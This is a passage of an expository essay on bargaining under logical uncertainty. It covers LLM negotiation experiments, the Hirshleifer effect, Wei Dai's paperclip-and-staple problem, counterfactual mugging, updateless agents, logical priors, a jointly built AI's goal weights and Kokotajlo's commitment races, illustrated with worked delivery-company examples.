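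In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models negotiate a harder contract, covering both a quantity and a payment, in which only the buyer knew how high demand would be. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35 per cent of the gains. With the roles reversed, the buyer got 52 per cent. All of these negotiations ended in agreement, and the difference in strength affected how the models divided the gains but did not noticeably change the total.

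These experiments can't show that computing power caused the differences, because a stronger model usually differs in its training too. Liang and Xu found that, among the leading models from three companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the other two. Computing power doesn't obviously explain that result.

An experiment that ran GPT-5.2 with low, medium and high reasoning effort came closer to isolating the effect of computation. More reasoning shortened the negotiations, but it had no statistically detectable effect on the rate of agreement, the total gains before counting delay, or the buyer's share. How patient each agent was told to be mattered much more. The buyer's share was 71 per cent when only the seller was in a great hurry and 40 per cent when only the buyer was.

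Extra reasoning may have changed so little because the deals needed little computing. In Liang and Xu's game, the best quantity was the average demand, 80 or 40 units, and the other two experiments were mostly about price. An experimenter could measure what computing power is worth in a negotiation like the delivery companies' by giving copies of one model different amounts of computing time and having them bargain over joint routes that neither copy had yet worked out.

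## Making the deal before or after the computation

If the delivery companies compute a joint plan before they sign, they learn whether pooling is worthwhile. In some negotiations, though, computing first prevents a deal that both sides wanted before either knew the result.

Suppose the city will give one of the two companies the profitable inner zone next year. A published formula determines the choice, but the calculation takes a day and nobody has done it. The company with the inner zone will earn 60 a week and the other will earn 20. Until somebody runs the formula, each company can treat its chances as even, as it would the chances that a remote digit of pi is odd. If each doubling of income matters equally to a company, this gamble is worth the same to it as a certain 34.6. Both companies therefore gain by agreeing to share their earnings equally, which gives each 40.

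If the city announces the result before they sign, the company that gets the inner zone will no longer agree to give up 20. The total stays at 80, but the companies lose an insurance contract that was worth 5.4 a week to each of them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1971. In the *Hirshleifer effect*, public information makes everyone worse off on average because it arrives before they have insured against what it reveals.

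Secret computation can also prevent the deal. If A can run the formula on Friday night, it will sign on Saturday only if it has lost. So if A is willing to sign, B infers that B has won the zone and refuses. The deal can fail even if A never ran the formula, if B suspects that it did. A right to withdraw made the pooling agreement safer, but it would ruin this deal because the winner would always withdraw.

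### Good's theorem and the assumption that fails

The Hirshleifer effect seems to conflict with Good's theorem, mentioned earlier, that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. If $a$ ranges over the agent's options and $s$ over the possible results of looking, the theorem is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid s]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

The left side is what the agent expects to get if it sees the result before choosing, and the right side is what it expects to get if it chooses without seeing it. The left side is at least as large because, whatever the result, the agent can still take the option it would otherwise have chosen, so its best option given the result is at least as good.

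The earlier bet on a binary digit of pi was an example, since the agent expected 0.6 if it chose at once and 0.8 if it computed the digit first.

The theorem assumes that the information takes no resources to get, that the agent revises its probabilities correctly, and that getting the information doesn't change what its options lead to. The last assumption fails in bargaining. A can share earnings only if B signs too, and B's willingness depends on what B knows and on what it thinks A knows. If A could run the formula without B suspecting, the theorem would hold for A. A would sign when it had lost and keep its 60 when it had won, which it would value as much as a guaranteed 49. B's position would then be worth only 28.3, less than if nobody had offered insurance.

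The parties should therefore sign before anyone can compute the result, though sometimes they learn it before they have a chance to sign.

### The paperclips and the staples

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes such a case. The reader is to imagine being a paperclip maximiser, an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Omega, a perfectly reliable being that often appears in thought experiments, explains that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and used it to decide what kind of universe to make:

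| Millionth digit | Who controls the universe | Paperclips it could make | Staples it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Even | Staple maximiser | $10^{20}$ | $10^{10}$ |

The universe can be used to make paperclips or staples, but not both. The paperclip maximiser checks the digit for itself and finds that it is odd. A staple maximiser then asks it to hand over control.

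The staple maximiser argues that both agents would have signed a contract to swap control before either knew the digit. The contract would have raised how much each could expect of what it wanted from $\tfrac12\cdot10^{10}$ to $\tfrac12\cdot10^{20}$, a factor of ten billion. A policy of honouring such deals is therefore far better for both, and timing is the only reason they never signed one.

The paperclip maximiser can reply that it now knows the digit. If it hands over control, it loses $10^{10}$ paperclips and gets nothing back, because the staple maximiser has no paperclips to offer and the universe in which it would have returned the favour doesn't exist.

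The dispute grew out of an earlier puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot10{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot100=4{,}950$$

dollars, yet an agent that has already seen tails can only lose by paying. An *updateless* agent pays. It picks the policy that looks best from its original probabilities and keeps to it, whatever it learns later. Vladimir Nesov, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaced the coin with a digit of pi.

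An updateless agent that pays after a coin lands tails can regard its payment as helping a version of itself that might have existed, because the coin could have landed heads. The change to a digit of pi matters because the millionth digit could not have been even, so to be updateless about it, the agent has to keep giving weight to a situation that it can prove is impossible.

### From a bet to a payment

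In the discussion of Dai's problem, Nesov first answered that the paperclip maximiser should keep everything, because both players know the digit and should use it, and the other universe has no value. Dai replied by supposing that Omega had explained the arrangement earlier, when the maximiser couldn't yet compute the digit, and had offered to let it replace itself with an agent that would hand over control. Accepting would have enormously raised its expected number of paperclips, and Dai asked what decision theory would refuse.

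Vladimir Slepnev set out the argument in six steps. He used the version with money, in which Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd and pays $10,000 if it is even.

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a successor program.
3. Suppose an agent has to write a program that will face Omega. The agent can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. The agent receives whatever the program wins or loses.
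4. The agent has only one thing to decide, which is whether the program pays if Omega asks.
5. Choosing "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
6. So an agent that is willing to bet on digits of pi should write a program that pays. By the first step, it should also pay if it faces Omega itself, even if it can compute the digit.

Nesov objected to the fourth step, arguing that the program doesn't have to choose between always paying and never paying, because it can compute the digit and act on the result. Slepnev at first thought this refuted the argument, but changed his mind because another participant, Tyrrell McAllister, had pointed out that Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd. Being asked therefore tells the program that the digit is odd, and computing the digit adds no useful information.

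That restores the fourth step but creates a new problem. Nesov agreed that there was only one decision to make, and concluded that the program should refuse. In the original puzzle, being asked shows an agent which of two possible situations it is in. Here, being asked also proves that the other situation was never possible, and the existing updateless theory had no rule for that kind of evidence.

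Both sides can accept McAllister's observation, so it doesn't settle the dispute. When the agent writes the program, it doesn't know whether Omega will ask, so it wants a program that pays. Once Omega asks, paying is a pure loss given the information the program then has. Each calculation is correct for the information it uses, and only the first step requires the program to defer to the earlier calculation. Someone who rejects that step can allow the agent to write a program that pays and still hold that an agent that never made a commitment should keep its money.

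Nesov changed position several times. Dai's question persuaded Nesov that the problem was confusing, since learning the digit seemed to make both players worse off whatever the digit was. Nesov then returned to the first answer, reasoning that the $10^{20}$ had only ever been available to the player without control, and that knowing the digit strengthens the player in control, who no longer needs a deal. Nesov later edited the same comment to retract this too. Dai admitted to also being confused.

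The delivery companies are also both worse off on average if the city announces its result early, so the feature that troubled Nesov isn't paradoxical in itself. Nobody concludes that the company with the inner zone owes the other company 20 a week under a contract they never signed. The Hirshleifer effect explains why both maximisers would have wanted a contract, but showing that they should act as if they had one requires a further argument, such as Slepnev's first step.

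Slepnev also offered a more ordinary reason to pay. About half of all such digits are even, so an agent that meets many Omegas, each with a different digit, does better by always paying. In 100 encounters it would pay about $5,000 and receive about $500,000, all in situations that really occur. Nesov replied that this changes the problem from a single encounter to a series, and Slepnev agreed. But repetition does give companies that face a new formula every year a good reason to honour an unwritten agreement to share. The company that gives up 20 this year can expect to receive 20 in about half the years that follow.

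### How much to pretend not to know

If an agent should honour deals it would have made in ignorance, it has to decide how much ignorance to assume. Dai asks what deal the paperclip maximiser would have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. Slepnev raised the same worry in a follow-up post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). By the time the program meets Omega, the digit may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If so, it would be paying to help a copy of itself in a world where arithmetic is different.

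One suggestion in the discussion of Dai's problem was to judge the deal from the earliest moment when the agent could have made a general commitment. For an AI, that means using roughly what its programmers knew when they wrote it. They knew the first digit of pi, so the AI owes nothing to anyone who would have gained if that digit had been even. They may not have known the millionth digit, so the AI might still be bound by a deal that depends on it.

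This draws a rather arbitrary line. An ordinary laptop can compute a million digits of pi in about a second. Two programmers could write the same AI on the same day, and the two copies would have different obligations if only one of the programmers had run the calculation.

Ignorance is also useful to an agent only up to a point. Abram Demski argues in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) that the agent should be ignorant enough to pay Omega but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the problem and acts at random. An agent that set aside all its arithmetic would no longer know that $10^{20}$ paperclips are more than $10^{10}$, so it would have no reason to want the swap.

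Omega also has to know what the agent would have done if the digit had been different, and one participant in the follow-up discussion objected that this question may have no answer. If the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd, so we can't say what the agent would do after verifying that it is even. A possible reply is to compare proof lengths. If there is a short proof that the agent pays when the digit is even, and only a very long proof that it doesn't, Omega can take the short one as the answer. The long proof would work by computing the digit and deriving a contradiction.

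This also suggests that a digit can stand in for a coin flip only if it is much harder to work out than the agent's own behaviour. The millionth digit of pi meets this condition for a simple agent, while 1 + 1 = 2 is too easy for any agent.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt by Slepnev and Paul Christiano to turn these ideas into an algorithm. The agent inherits a *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that its creators couldn't settle, and never revises it. Taken literally, this would make the agent choose badly on ordinary bets. Offered a bet that pays $10,000 if a digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd, the agent would accept without computing the digit, for an expected gain of $4,950. It could expect $5,000 by computing the digit first and accepting only if it was even.

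Slepnev and Christiano avoid this by having the agent choose a program to run instead of an answer. For the ordinary bet, the best program computes the digit and accepts only if it is even. For counterfactual mugging, a program that computes the digit and then refuses to pay earns nothing in either case, while one that simply pays is worth 4,950. The agent behaves sensibly in both problems while using the same prior.

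The agent predicts what a program would earn by sampling random proofs, some of them from theories that contain a false statement about pi. Such a theory is contradictory and so proves every statement, but a short proof about the agent's winnings doesn't have to use the contradiction.

The method still needs somebody to choose the prior, and an agent can't ignore mathematics forever. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes the remaining task as finding out how an agent can learn and use logical facts without conflicting with its earlier self. The earlier self cared about worlds that the later self knows to be impossible, and no fixed set of weights seems to suit both.

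### Setting a joint AI's goals now or later

Dai's practical example is two people who are building an AI together and have different goals for it. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each goal. They could agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions, which measure how much each of them values each outcome. Or they could give the AI both functions separately and let it set the weights later using a formal bargaining rule, once it has more information.

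Suppose two people, Maya and Tom, are bargaining over how an AI will divide 100 units of resources between their goals. Each unit will produce 3 if spent on one person's goal and 1 if spent on the other's. Which goal gets the higher return depends on calculations that nobody can do yet, and Maya and Tom consider the two cases equally likely. If they fix equal weights for their goals now, the AI will later spend all 100 units on the goal with the higher return. If the AI instead waits until the calculations are done and then applies the Nash bargaining solution, with each person getting zero if there is no deal, it will give each goal 50 units.

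| Agreement | Result for the better-served goal | Result for the other goal | Average for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, fixed now | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Nash solution, applied later | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Equal weights, with at least 20 units for each goal | 240 | 20 | 130 |

Fixing the weights now gives both people a higher average, for the same reason that the maximisers wanted to swap. Maya gives up resources in the case where they would do little for her, and in return gets more in the case where they would do a lot. If the figures are utilities, they already include her attitude to risk, so she should prefer an average of 150 to an average of 100.

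But the early agreement depends heavily on the odds. If Maya is wrong about them and the AI was nearly always going to serve Tom's goal better, she has given up almost everything. The agreement must also hold afterwards, when one of them will have nothing and a strong reason to undo it. The third row is a compromise that accepts a lower average to limit both risks.

Dai also asks whether Maya and Tom should bargain as if they knew less than they do. If Maya has already learned that the AI will serve Tom's goal better, equal weights will give her nothing, while the later rule would give her 50. She would agree to bargain as if she didn't know this only if she thought she was bound by deals she never made, so the answer depends on the dispute about Omega.

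Someone in the discussion applied the problem to a single person with conflicting values, and suggested that it might be wise to keep the conflict open until the person knows more instead of settling on a fixed compromise. Someone replied that this is the safe default, because an agent that doesn't know whether information matters shouldn't discard it when it is easy to keep. This is sound advice for one person, but when two people leave the weights open, each also has time to try to influence the later bargain.

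### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how that could go wrong. The post is about *consequentialists*, meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether its present options result from someone's malicious behaviour. If another party has already made an unfair demand and can't take it back, a consequentialist accepts whenever it expects refusing to be worse.

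For the delivery companies, pooling has an attainable value of 85, and an even split of the surplus gives A 47.5 and B 37.5. If A binds itself to accept nothing below 54, that leaves 31 for B, which accepts because its fallback is 30. B could also bind itself to accept nothing below 44. The table gives A's weekly earnings first and B's second.

| | B is flexible | B insists on 44 |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | 47.5, 37.5 | 41, 44 |
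| A insists on 54 | 54, 31 | 40, 30 |

Game theorists call this kind of game *Chicken*. If each company chooses without seeing the other's choice, A does better by insisting whenever it thinks B is more than 13 per cent likely to be flexible. In the equilibrium where both companies use the same strategy, each insists about 87 per cent of the time, and three quarters of the deals fail. Each company gains 1.9 a week on average, compared with 7.5 if both had stayed flexible.

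If commitments are visible, the company that commits first wins, so every hour B spends on computation gives A another hour to commit. But a company that commits early doesn't yet know how much there is to divide. Suppose A binds itself on Friday to take 54, and on Monday its software produces a plan worth 80. B would be left with 26 and refuses, so the companies lose a surplus of 10 that they could have shared if A had waited. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is worse among agents that can observe or predict each other's thoughts, because they can't bluff and always have a reason to commit before thinking any longer.

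Kokotajlo also tells of a friend who announced during a board game, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move." Kokotajlo made the move anyway. Agents gain less from making early demands when others resist bullying even if resisting leaves them worse off. In the table, A has no reason to insist if it believes that B is at least 87 per cent likely to refuse an unfair demand.

An updateless agent can think for as long as it likes and then do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, so it might seem to have no need to race to commit. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had never considered some other fair way to divide the gains. But conflict is still possible, because if both agents deliberately ignore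 each other's demands to protect their bargaining power, they are back in the game of Chicken, and each will insist on its own demand if it expects the other to give way.

Another proposal is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. If A demands 54, B could accept with a probability of 53 per cent. A's gain over its fallback would then average 7.4, slightly less than the 7.5 it gets from an even split, so A couldn't profit by being greedy. If A was greedy anyway, B would still reach a deal about half the time.

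DiGiovanni objects that this works only if the other side adapts to the policy or has also adopted it. B commits to its policy without seeing A's so that A can't exploit it, and A may ignore B's policy for the same reason. DiGiovanni still expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more agents will accept a symmetrical division than a lopsided one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to limit the damage when two agents disagree about what is fair. Each starts from the division it considers fair and makes a series of concessions, each of which leaves both agents slightly worse off than the one before. They meet at an outcome that wastes some value but is better than no deal, and neither gains by starting from a greedier position.

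An agent may still refuse to take part. DiGiovanni imagines a paperclip maximiser that expects its opponent to back down if a disagreement would be very destructive. A procedure that makes disagreement less destructive would encourage the opponent to demand more, so the paperclip maximiser prefers not to use it. The opponent could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure, but it would then have to prove what that demand would have been.

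Ordinary companies have some protection from this because they find it hard to bind themselves. A's directors can announce that they will accept nothing below 54, but B knows that they can change their minds later. A company that negotiated through a program and let the other side read the code would give up that protection.
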